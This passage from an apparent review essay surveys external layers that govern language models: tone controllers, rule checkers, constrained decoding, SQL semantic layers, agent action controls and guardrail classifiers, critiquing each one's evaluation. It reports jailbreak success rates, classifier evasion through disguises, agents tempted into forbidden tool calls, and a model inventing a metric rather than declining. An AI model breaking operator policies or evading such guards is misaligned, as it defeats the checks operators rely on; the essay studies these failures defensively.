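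*Gubernaut* reports its developer's own test on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model generated replies with and without the layer, and all four then rated every reply for reactivity from 1 (calm) to 5, giving 16 pairings of generator and judge. The regulated replies were rated calmer in 15 pairings, and significantly so in 13. The developer had set a target in advance of calmer ratings in all 16, and reports that the layer missed it.

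The layer had a larger effect on models that were more reactive without it. Averaged over the judges, it lowered reactivity by 1.48 points for Gemini, 0.61 for Claude, 0.47 for Grok and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, whose reactivity was already low. All three pairings without a statistically significant effect had GPT-5.5 as the generator. The developer interprets this as a limit on what such a layer can add to a well-trained model, which seems right.

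The baseline was the ungoverned host, running on a plain assistant prompt at its usual temperature. The developer left a comparison with a fixed "stay calm" instruction for later and calls it the most important next experiment. Without that comparison, the results show that the whole package makes replies calmer, but not that the controller is responsible.

This gap is more serious because the counts of 15 and 13 come from 17 single messages, not long conversations, so they cannot show what accumulating arousal adds. Also, in an earlier practice run, a software fault kept valence out of the controller. Provocation stayed at zero and the inhibiting instruction never triggered, yet the run's results still passed. The developer attributes those results to the calm default instruction, a module that describes the assistant's identity and values, and lower temperature, but a fixed prompt and a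 temperature setting could supply most of these.

The developer's main evidence for the controller is that, in scripted ten-turn conversations, arousal rose during the attack and fell after the user apologised. But the formula lowers arousal once the appraiser stops reporting hostility, so the fall reveals little about the host. The judges' ratings of the replies are better evidence, and these stayed at 1 or 2 on every turn after the apology. A fixed instruction might have done as well. The developer predicts that it would either lose its effect under sustained attack or leave the host too flat to respond warmly to an apology, a prediction worth testing.

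The test also measured only reactivity and how much the assistant talked about itself, not whether the calmer replies were as helpful or accurate, or how much delay the layer added. The developer has withheld the scoring rubric and the layer's prompts and constants, so outsiders can rescore the published replies with other judges but can't rebuild the layer.

### Separating the writer from the checker

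Tone is only a small part of what operators want to control. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, offer a useful distinction for the rest. They treat norms as constraints, which an action either satisfies or violates, and values as objectives, which an action promotes to some degree. In a situation *s*, a system that respects both picks

*a*\* = arg max *v*(*s*, *a*), for actions *a* in the acceptable region

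The norms define the acceptable region, and *v* measures how far each action promotes the value. For the bank, the ban on tax advice is a norm and clarity is a value, so an answer that gives tax advice is unacceptable no matter how clear it is.

*SAFi* handles norms and values in different components, which it names after faculties of the mind. The Intellect, a language model, drafts an answer. The Will, a second language model, compares the draft with written prohibitions and either approves it or blocks it, in which case the user gets a rejection message. After an approved answer has gone out, a third model, the Conscience, scores it −1, 0 or 1 on each of the operator's values. The Spirit, which is ordinary code, multiplies these scores by the values' weights to get a profile *p* and updates a running average *μ*:

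*μ*ₜ = *β* *μ*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *p*ₜ

In the finance example, the client's best interest has a weight of 0.4, and prudence, transparency and objectivity have 0.2 each. An answer that scores 0 on prudence and 1 on the other three has the profile (0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.2). The Spirit measures how far each new profile points away from the running average, and the Intellect gets a short coaching note based on this measurement for the next turn.

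*SAFi*'s developer tested it on 200 prompts, half for a financial educator and half for a health assistant. The test used a better baseline than *Gubernaut*'s because it gave the same drafting model, gpt-oss-120b, all the rules and values in its system prompt. *SAFi* made the expected decision on 98.5 per cent of prompts, while the baseline did so on 85 per cent in finance and 91 per cent in health. Nearly all of the difference came from 80 trap questions designed to make the model break a rule. *SAFi* passed 78 of these and the baseline passed 58. For example, when asked what house a person on $75,000 a year could afford, the baseline gave a price range, although its prompt forbade personal financial advice.

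This is decent evidence that a second model catches violations the first one commits despite its instructions, but it isn't evidence for the rest of the design. The test scored only whether the system approved or blocked each answer, and the Conscience and the Spirit act only after an answer has gone out. A plain checker with the same prohibitions might have scored just as well. The test also counted blocking a draft as a success on the trap questions, even where a careful general answer would have served the user better.

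In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) express the norms in formal logic. GRACE's Moral Module determines which types of action are permissible, the host chooses a specific action of a permitted type, and a Guard checks that choice before it takes effect. The Moral Module contains rules that link reasons to actions and a ranking that resolves conflicts between the rules. A human overseer or some other authority corrects the module case by case.

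Their worked example is a therapy assistant that starts with a rule to protect sensitive data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Only the data rule applies, since the patient's location is sensitive, so the assistant keeps the location private and does nothing else. The overseer objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the Moral Module gains a third rule, ranked above data protection, to report such risks.

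Suppose the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about the patient's wishes then conflicts with the rule about risk, and neither has priority, so the Moral Module permits either course and the host chooses. If the host decides to report the risk by phone, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

This design is attractive because anyone can see which rule led to which result, argue with it and change it. But in the hardest version of the case, the decision goes back to the host model, at least until an overseer adds a ranking. The rules also operate on symbols such as "foreseeable harm", so some component must first recognise that a patient's words match one of them. If it misses a veiled remark, the correct rule never applies. Jahn and colleagues report no measured test and so no baseline. They mention two proof-of-concept implementations,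 one for language models, and leave evaluation of the full architecture to later work.

### Learning norms and values instead of writing them down

*SAFi* and GRACE need someone to state the rules, which is difficult when a community's norms are unwritten. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied modules that infer a norm from examples and edit the host's draft to fit it. In the experiment, a small model joins two others discussing exam questions. The two enforce a hidden, deliberately silly norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the small model breaks the norm, they reply "No response." and don't share their reasoning with it.

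Wynn and colleagues tried four designs for the module. The first edits the draft directly to resemble the others' messages. The second writes down the rule it infers, then applies it. The third compares messages the group accepted with those it rejected, and the fourth keeps estimates of what each member believes the norm is. The baseline had a memory of the last ten discussions but no module, and it mostly failed to follow the norms, even with a Claude Sonnet model. All four designs did considerably better, though results varied widely with the type of norm and the model behind the module. Some of the gain may come from alerting the model that there is a norm to find, which a sentence in the prompt could also do.

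The modules were poor at distinguishing norms from habits, and they copied individual members' quirks that nobody enforced. In one case the only real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module produced a rule that also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Wynn and colleagues then made copying these habits hurt performance by capping answers at 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. An operator who used such a module to learn a workplace's conventions would risk copying its members' personal habits too.

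*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the Stable Value Guidance Transformer, which learns its value from labelled examples of safe and harmful text. It governs the host model only partly from outside. The value module is separate and the host's weights stay frozen, but the module reads the host's activations and adds to them, so it needs an open-weight model.

The module takes activations from a middle or late stage of the host and converts them into a shorter list of 128 or 256 numbers, called the value state. A simple classifier scores that state for harm, and the gradient of the score gives the direction in which it would improve fastest. The module turns this direction into five to ten "bridge tokens", which are extra vectors placed between the prompt and the answer. The later stages of the host use these vectors as they would use real text. Every five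 tokens, the module recomputes the vectors and mixes 20 per cent of the new version with 80 per cent of the old, so that its guidance adapts to the answer without changing abruptly.

Chen and colleagues compared the module with a system prompt, DPO training using LoRA, and two methods that edit activations, ITI and RE-Control. The attacks came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the figures are the percentage that succeeded on two of the four host models.

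| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 67.0 | 77.2 |
| System prompt | 37.0 | 38.8 |
| DPO with LoRA | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| ITI | 28.7 | 34.4 |
| RE-Control | 30.5 | 28.7 |
| Value module | 18.5 | 17.2 |

These figures are more convincing than the paper's headline claim of a cut of over 70 per cent in "harmful scores". The classifier that produces those scores is part of the method, whereas a separate classifier judged the HarmBench answers. Chen and colleagues also had three other judges score 100 of the attacks on Llama. All three put the success rate at 20 or 21 per cent with the module and between 63 and 67 per cent without it.

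The refusal rates are less reliable because they come from a search for phrases such as "I cannot". In one of the paper's examples, a reply to a request for help destroying a historical artefact begins "I cannot recommend it enough" and counts as a refusal.

The side effects on Llama were small. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 14.8 to 16.4 per cent. Accuracy fell from 55 to 53 per cent on general knowledge and from 64 to 61 per cent on arithmetic. Generation took 52 to 65 per cent longer, which is a major drawback for a busy service.

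The most informative baseline was prefix tuning, which trains a fixed set of extra vectors with the same safety objective. On Llama, 31.5 per cent of attacks succeeded with prefix tuning and 18.5 per cent with the module, so recomputing the vectors from a value state seems to help. The system prompt and ITI baselines were less informative, because the prompt was a generic request to be helpful, harmless and honest and to refuse harmful requests, and ITI was run at only one strength. All four host models were small, with at most about 7 billion weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that operators could swap in different modules for different cultures or individuals, but they trained and tested only one value, a general notion of safety taken from public datasets.

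## Can a layer fix what terms and commands mean?

A layer can fix what a term or command means if someone defines it formally and software checks each output against the definition. In an earlier example, a company counted customers as active only if their status was "active". A program can check a database query for that condition without using a language model to interpret the word. Formal layers are therefore the most dependable way to control meaning, but only where someone can state the meaning as a rule.

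### Keeping generation inside a grammar

Developers often use a grammar during decoding to make a model produce well-formed output. The grammar determines which tokens may come next, and the layer sets the probability of all others to zero. An ordinary grammar covers only form, but *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) adds rules about context.

Their hardest test is Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a model plans how a robot hand should stack coloured blocks. Suppose a red block and a blue block are on the table, the hand is empty, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one.

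| Plan | Grammatical | Valid in context | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up blue, pick up red | yes | no, the hand is full | no |
| pick up blue, put down blue | yes | yes | no |
| pick up blue, stack blue on red | yes | yes | yes |

An ordinary grammar permits the first plan because it consists of real actions on real blocks. SEM-CTRL attaches logical conditions to the grammar's rules, such as that the hand must be empty before it picks anything up, and adds facts about the starting position. Before each token, a logic solver works out which tokens keep the plan valid. The layer rules out all other tokens and rescales the probabilities of the valid ones, as in the refund example. The rescaled probability is *q*. Suppose each action is one token and, after "pick up blue", the host gives 0.5 to picking up red, 0.3 to putting blue down and 0.2 to stacking blue on red. Picking up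 red is invalid, so the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The plan will now be valid, but putting blue down, the most probable next action, achieves nothing.

SEM-CTRL therefore also searches for a plan that works. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which completes many plans, scores them, and uses the scores to decide what to try next. At each point it picks the action with the highest value of

*Q* + *β* *q* √*N* / (1 + *n*)

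Here *Q* is the average score of the plans tried through that action (0 if there are none), *N* is the number of tries from this point, *n* is the number that used this action, and *β* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *β* is 1 and the first try puts blue down, leading to a plan that scores −2. Putting blue down is now worth −2 + 0.6/2 = −1.7, while stacking is worth 0.4. So the search tries stacking next, reaches the goal and gets the top score of 1.

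Albinhassan and colleagues tested the parts separately on 50 problems with two Llama models. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Host alone | 0 | 30 |
| Context rules, no search | 6 | 40 |
| Best of many samples, no rules | 6 | 66 |
| Tree search, no rules | 12 | 46 |
| Best of many samples, context rules | 56 | 90 |
| Tree search, context rules (SEM-CTRL) | 76 | 98 |

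With the context rules, every plan was valid, but without search the small model solved only 6 per cent of problems. On the full set of 600 problems, SEM-CTRL solved 96.8 per cent with the larger host. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98.5 per cent without any layer, and the difference was not statistically significant. A strong model can therefore match the layer's accuracy on this puzzle, but without the layer its plans are not guaranteed to be valid.

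Without the layer, all of Llama 70B's plans for the 50 problems were grammatical, but only 40 per cent were valid in context. The results were similar on tasks with strings of letters, such as writing equal numbers of a, b and c in that order, where 99 per cent of its answers were grammatical and 39 per cent were valid in context.

Albinhassan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on Blocksworld examples. Fine-tuning alone solved at most 16 per cent of the 50 problems, SEM-CTRL alone solved 76 per cent, and the two together solved 90 per cent. The comparison favours SEM-CTRL because the fine-tuned model gave one answer per problem, while the unmodified model with SEM-CTRL tried 71 full plans on average, guided by a score for distance from the goal. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such score.

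The checks took about 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem and 123 seconds per letter string. Someone also has to write the rules in a specialised logic language, and each rule must be strictly true or false, which excludes tasks such as summarising. Programming suits this approach better because programming languages already have formal rules. *ChopChop* (2025) lets developers program their own constraints on meaning, such as consistent use of data types. *AGDecode* (2026) applies the approach to safety properties of C programs.

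### When the form is right and the content is missing

*ATLAS-RTC* (Cruz, 2026) controls output formats less rigidly. A "contract" lists the fields an output needs and the tokens allowed at each stage, such as a field name or the start of a value. At every token, the layer estimates the risk that the output will break the contract. As the risk rises, the layer first adjusts token probabilities, then lowers the temperature, then blocks tokens, and finally deletes the last few tokens and tries again. It leaves values mostly unconstrained because strict blocking there would damage the content.

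In Cruz's own test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of tool calls that worked at the first attempt rose from 20.6 to 58.3 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as 28.3.) The success rate for search calls rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent; they had failed because the host added openings such as "Sure". The rate for email calls fell from 16.7 per cent to 0, mostly because they lacked required fields such as the summary, and the layer can enforce a format but can't supply the email's content.

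Cruz leaves detecting drift in meaning to future work. The contract has a place for "semantic anchors", but the current system doesn't use them. The test also lacks the obvious baseline, ordinary grammar-constrained decoding. That method made 100 per cent of outputs well formed in Albinhassan and colleagues' test on JSON, a common data format, so it's still unclear whether ATLAS-RTC's more elaborate controller adds anything.

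### Definitions as context and definitions as code

Many companies let employees ask questions of a database in ordinary language, which a model translates into SQL, the standard language for database queries. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes a semantic layer as a formal mapping between business concepts and the tables that hold the data. The layer records, for example, how to calculate each approved metric. A developer can put these definitions in the prompt or have code reject any query that departs from them.

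Context alone helps models a lot in interpreting terms. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) found that models from the Claude and GPT families all answered more accurately when given definitions, and that a smaller model with definitions consistently beat a larger one without them.

*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) combines context in the prompt with checks in code. For example, a manager responsible for the West region asks for last month's service revenue. A model given only the table structure wrote a query that ran without error but covered every region and included unfinished orders. GROUND adds the approved definitions and the manager's access rule to the prompt. Code then checks the query's tables, formula, joins, filters and access restriction, among other things. If a check fails, the model gets a list of the failures and up to three chances to revise.

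Pillai tested this on 100 questions about invented car-dealer data, using Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Row-level security limits which rows each user may see.

| What the model gets | Missing filters (%) | Breaches of row-level security (%) | Correct results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Approved definitions as context | 0 | 35 | 50 |
| GROUND | 0 | 0 | 95 |

On 40 questions about real vehicle-safety data, the definitions alone left breaches on 33 per cent of questions, and GROUND again had none. (Pillai's discussion of earlier work gives a range of 35 to 47 per cent for definitions alone, which the result tables don't support.)

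The experiment doesn't establish Pillai's conclusion that only enforcement delivers governance, because it didn't test a model that had the access policy but no checks. The model that received definitions as context never received the policy, so it could hardly have followed it. GROUND's model had the policy in its prompt, and 73 of its 82 queries passed every check at the first attempt, while 9 needed revision. Without the checks, at most 11 per cent of its queries would therefore have contained a violation that the checks could detect.

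The zeros also need caution, because the same code checks and scores GROUND's queries. The vehicle-safety data provide better evidence, since Pillai wrote the correct queries for them by hand. GROUND reproduced the right values for all the questions in the main run, compared with 68 per cent for the model given only the definitions.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its threat scenarios tempt an agent to break an operator's policy. Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in 98.5 per cent of scenarios without the policy and in 14.8 per cent with the policy in its prompt. Other language models acting as external guards still let through between 10 and 17 per cent. Putting the policy in the prompt thus prevented most violations, but using a second model as a guard did not eliminate the rest.

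Code can fix what a term or command means when the query contains everything the check needs. For example, code can check whether a query includes a restriction to the West region, regardless of which model wrote it. In repeated runs with four models, GROUND had no breaches of row-level security and no missing filters.

Noticing an undefined term is harder, because the check has to compare the query with what the user meant. Pillai wrote 40 difficult questions, 16 of which asked for plausible metrics that the company had neither defined nor listed as forbidden. On all three runs, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for "year-over-year change" instead of declining. GROUND includes an instruction to decline in such cases but no check that enforces it. Enforcement also doesn't make a weak model accurate. On these questions, Llama 3.3 70B broke no access rules under GROUND but got only 25 per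 cent of results right.

GROUND used five times as many tokens as the model that saw only the table structure, and took 1.3 times as long. Most of the extra tokens came from the definitions in the prompt, not from revisions.

### "Semantic kernels" made of text

The difference between context and enforcement matters for WFGY, a self-published project presented as a way to repair a model's reasoning through text alone. In *WFGY 1.0*, PSBigBig tells users to upload a PDF to a model and reports a 42.1 per cent gain in reasoning success. *WFGY 3.0 "Singularity Demo"* reports that the first version raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from about 68 to 91 per cent.

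*WFGY Core 2.0 as a Text-Only Reasoning Layer* describes the second version as "purely a system prompt". The prompt defines a "tension" of 1 − cos(*I*, *G*) between the intended and the generated meaning, and tells the model to rebalance its attention accordingly. But no code computes this quantity or changes the model's attention, so the model can only write text as though it had done so.

The published tests provide little evidence. One prompt has a model simulate three conditions in a single session and then score the improvement, though the post warns against treating that score as scientific proof. The project page, onestardao's *WFGY*, has the model rate its own answers with and without the method, and advises users to tell the model to keep "an open mind". In a proper test, someone other than the developer would run the same tasks in separate sessions, score the results against known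 answers, and include a prompt of similar length that only asks for careful reasoning.

### Typed instructions for agents

An agent's commands can also have fixed meanings. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) requires an agent's code to pass a type check before it runs. If the developer asks for an integer, the code may calculate and return one, but it may not read a file or contact a server.

*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that issue ordinary commands. Its system, Arbiter-K, treats everything the model writes as a proposal. It converts each proposed action into a record with a type (read, write or execute) and labels for confidentiality, trustworthiness and risk. For example, if an agent proposes a command that reads the computer's password file and sends it to an outside website, Arbiter-K records an "execute" instruction with high confidentiality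 and low trustworthiness, and a rule blocks that combination. The system also marks data from untrusted sources and anything derived from it, and keeps marked data out of sensitive actions until a check or a person clears it.

Wen and colleagues replayed 1,914 unsafe steps from earlier attacks on agents. The built-in rules of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, blocked 6.2 per cent of them, and adding Arbiter-K raised this to 93.0 per cent. The number of harmless steps blocked also rose, from 22 to 35 out of 312. Rules applied to one instruction at a time blocked 93.0 per cent of the unsafe steps on their own, so this test offers little evidence that tracking data between steps adds protection. The replay also stopped at the unsafe step, so it can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another route.

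Most of the remaining misses involved fetching web pages and reading files, which look the same whether the purpose is harmless or not. The rules are exact, but they depend on correct labels. GRACE's rule about foreseeable harm had a similar weakness, because it applied only after some component had identified the harm.

### A guarantee covers only what someone defined

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined three agent benchmarks with explicit rules, such as an airline's rule against changing a booking once the passenger has flown part of it. They found that code could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, nearly all with simple checks. When the enforceable rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. The paper's code checks eliminated these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks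 as without them.

That leaves about a quarter of the requirements to the model's judgement, even in benchmarks chosen because their rules were explicit. In their review of 80 agent safety benchmarks, 85 per cent had no requirement precise enough to verify.

Rules can also miss things that seem too obvious to define. In an early version of GROUND, a query for the last quarter of 2025 followed every rule but returned nothing, because it searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4". Pillai fixed this by adding a rule about dates.

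Other requirements can't be expressed in the rule language. *MetaAct* (2026) offers a fixed menu of rule types and acknowledges that it can't constrain failures outside the menu. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data, which a check on a single tool call can't detect. *Sapien* (2026) can express order and data flow, but it relies on a language-model classifier for conditions written in ordinary language, so its guarantee doesn't cover them.

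*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) tested the limit directly on one of Hong and colleagues' benchmarks, in which an agent works with medical records under a policy of 88 rules. Hong and colleagues had coded 23 of these rules, about a quarter, and accurately reported no violations of them. Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops policy software, used language models to turn more of the policy into code. When they replayed the same 300 runs, their rules blocked 167 (55.7 per cent).

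The 167 blocked runs may not all have been harmful. Language models wrote the new rules, which blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The two rules that triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. A hospital might want both rules, but it would have little use for an agent that can almost never update a record. Turning more of a policy into code closes gaps, but someone still has to check that the code does what the policy's writers intended.

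## How well do layers that check, block or rewrite text work?

Filters can stop most harmful content of the kinds their developers trained them on, and one of the strongest adds only about 1 per cent to the host model's computation. They are less reliable on unfamiliar text, and determined testers have found gaps even in the strongest ones. Operators need filters for rules that ordinary code can't enforce, such as "don't help anyone build a weapon".

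### From fixed categories to written policies

Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, is the best-known early guardrail classifier. It is a Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to label a request or an answer "safe" or "unsafe", using a fixed list of risk categories (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *TRACE*, 2026). Meta later built new versions on Llama 3 and Llama 4, and Google, NVIDIA and others released similar classifiers.

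According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers usually train such classifiers on thousands of texts that they have labeled under a policy. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. When the policy changes, the developers have to retrain the classifier.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the operator's written policy as input, along with the text to check, and reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and revise it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard with open weights in October 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights.

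OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and passed an item only if it labelled the item correctly under every policy. The larger version passed 46.3 per cent of items, compared with 32.5 per cent for the general-purpose model it was built from and 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every text is slow and takes a lot of computation. In some areas, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and applies its internal reasoning model only to the texts they flag. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16 per cent of total computation in some of its launches.

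### Do these classifiers follow the policy they read?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested policy-reading classifiers built by others. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest has about 16 independent rules. The next has about 29 rules, including exceptions and conditions. The hardest restates such a policy in invented terminology, to keep a model from relying on what it already knows about safety. The figures below are the percentages of conversations in which a model listed exactly the rules the conversation broke.

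| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

The classifier handles single rules fairly well but does poorly when many rules interact. Checking one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already attached, raised its score on the middle policies from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent, but took roughly 29 calls per conversation instead of one. A common mistake, even for GPT-5.5, was to react to keywords, for instance by counting a statement against a chatbot that had only quoted or denied it.

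Exact matching is a strict standard, and mistakes in the benchmark's labels also lower the scores, but neither explains a score as low as 0.2 per cent. An average conversation breaks about six rules, and an operator may only need to know whether it breaks any. Language models produced the labels, and experts agreed with over 90 per cent of those they reviewed. If 2 per cent of labels were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would match the labels for all 16 rules in only 72 per cent of conversations.

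*LPG* (2026), which proposes a rival classifier, tested whether classifiers' verdicts depend on the written rule. Its experimenters took texts that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the classifiers again, so the correct verdict was now "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier designed for operators' own policies, gave that verdict in only 36 per cent of cases. An ordinary Qwen model with half as many weights did so in 64 per cent, or 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard may have learned in training which content usually counts as a violation, so it could keep enforcing a rule after an operator deletes it.

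### Eighteen classifiers on the same texts

In TRACE, Wu and colleagues from a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco compared 18 guardrail classifiers, none of them their own. They selected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four small models respond to them. Two of these models had been modified to remove their refusals, which ensured plenty of harmful answers. Three larger models then labelled every prompt, answer and piece of reasoning as safe or unsafe by majority vote.

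The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| Classifier | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 1, 7B | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |
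| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

The best current classifiers are far better than the original Llama Guard, though Llama Guard 4 did worse than its smaller predecessor. Of the 18 classifiers, 14 judged prompts best and reasoning worst. Reasoning needs its own check because a model can work out the details of a harmful plan in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. An operator who shows users the reasoning but filters only the answer would expose those details.

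The F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier more often misses unsafe text or flags safe text. Google's ShieldGemma mostly erred by flagging safe text, while Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard mostly erred by missing unsafe text. YuFeng-XGuard was more balanced on answers, missing 10.6 per cent of the unsafe ones and flagging 14.8 per cent of the safe ones. Those error rates produce a high F1 score on a test where 45 per cent of answers are unsafe. In ordinary traffic, where harmful exchanges are rare, almost all of its flags would be false, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed for a much lower false positive rate. When attackers used the most effective of the test's ten disguises, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 score on answers fell to 35.2.

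YuFeng-XGuard may also have had an advantage, because several of its developers helped create S-Eval, the dataset that the unsafe prompts came from. The safe prompts came from a different collection, so any classifier could have sorted some prompts by style instead of content.

Some of these classifiers output explanations with their verdicts, which should help people check the verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence, and the best score for overlapping words was only 14.9 out of 100. A sound explanation that was worded differently would also score low, but the result still gives operators little reason to trust that the explanations show why a classifier blocked something.

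### From a perfect score to zero

A high score is weak evidence that a classifier works if its training data included the test items or close copies of them, a problem called benchmark contamination. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme case, from a test of protectai-v2, an existing detector of attacks on language models. The detector scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on 50 items that overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 items from JBB-Behaviors, a benchmark that was new to it.

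Neves and colleagues conclude that the detector had memorised known attacks. This is plausible, but the two tests also measure different things. The 50 items include prompts written to manipulate a model, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plainly worded requests, half of them harmful. A detector trained to spot manipulation might miss a harmful request that contains none. The score of zero on JBB-Behaviors also depends on the detector's threshold, since a filter that flagged every item would have scored 0.667.

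GuardNet, the researchers' own detector, scored 0.92 on the 50 items, but this was its best result at any threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it scored 0.77. On the 200 new items it scored 0.714, barely better than flagging everything, and it flagged 53 per cent of the harmless requests. Two ordinary language models that the team prompted to act as detectors did better, at 0.81 and 0.83, but GuardNet is much smaller and about 400 times as fast on the same hardware.

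A classifier can also fail when the format changes, even if the harm is the same. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on records of agents' actions and on unfamiliar policies. PolicyGuard-4B did well on the policy test it was built for but failed on the agent records. Every public classifier tested was also badly calibrated on at least one unfamiliar format, with an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. This matters because many systems use a classifier's confidence to decide whether to block a text, let it pass or send it to a person.

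Pham and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting 1,000 safety cases in several formats and training a small Qwen classifier to treat all versions of a case alike. In their own tests, its F1 score rose by 45 points on average across three unfamiliar benchmarks, and its scores on ordinary prompts and answers hardly changed. The gain suggests that much of the weakness came from narrow training data rather than the classifier's small size.

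### Rewriting the draft instead of blocking it

A filter that blocks an answer leaves the user with a refusal, even if only one sentence was harmful. A corrector rewrites the draft instead. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model that takes the question and the host's draft and writes a better answer. Correcting an answer is easier to learn than writing a good one from scratch, so a small corrector can improve the answers of a much larger host. The corrector needs only text, so it can work with many hosts, including closed ones.

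Ji and colleagues tested their own 7-billion-parameter corrector on 11 language models and report that it improved helpfulness by 68.9 per cent and harmlessness by 22.8 per cent on average. A smaller corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard for answers to general instructions, from 55.0 to 58.3 per cent.

When a second model corrects a finished draft, the user has to wait for both models to write an answer. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) shortened the wait by correcting one sentence at a time. The corrector copies a good sentence or rewrites a bad one, and the main model continues from the corrected text, so an error in one sentence doesn't shape the rest of the answer. They report that a corrector with 2 billion weights improved a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model by 76.1 per cent in helpfulness and 36.0 per cent in harmlessness, and that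 a larger corrector improved a Llama 3 model by 3.5 per cent in mathematics.

Other developers have divided the work among specialised correctors. *Aligners* (2024) trains one for each criterion, along with small classifiers called inspectors that decide which correctors an answer needs. This makes it easy to add or remove a criterion, but the operator has to run many models. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues point out in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) that each separate model also has to process the whole conversation again, because it can't use the intermediate results the host model has already stored for every token.

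Campbell and colleagues avoid this overhead by running the correctors on the host. They use a variant of LoRA whose added matrices affect only the tokens after a trigger phrase, so the stored results for earlier tokens remain valid. The host writes its draft with its original weights. A trigger phrase then switches on a router, which assigns the draft to one of six types of harm, such as violence or social bias, or to none. If the router finds harm, another phrase switches on the matching corrector, which rewrites the draft. Otherwise, the draft can go out unchanged. Only someone who can run the host and add these matrices to it can use this design.

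The router achieved an F1 score above 80 per cent. This score measures agreement with Granite Guardian, the IBM classifier that supplied the labels, so the router may have learned Granite Guardian's mistakes too. For one of the three training datasets, Campbell and colleagues paired each unsafe answer with every safe answer to the same prompt, however different the two were. A corrector trained on such pairs may learn to write a new answer instead of repairing the draft. That would still remove the harm, but it would lose the main advantage of a corrector, which is that it keeps the good parts of the draft.

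### Constitutional Classifiers++

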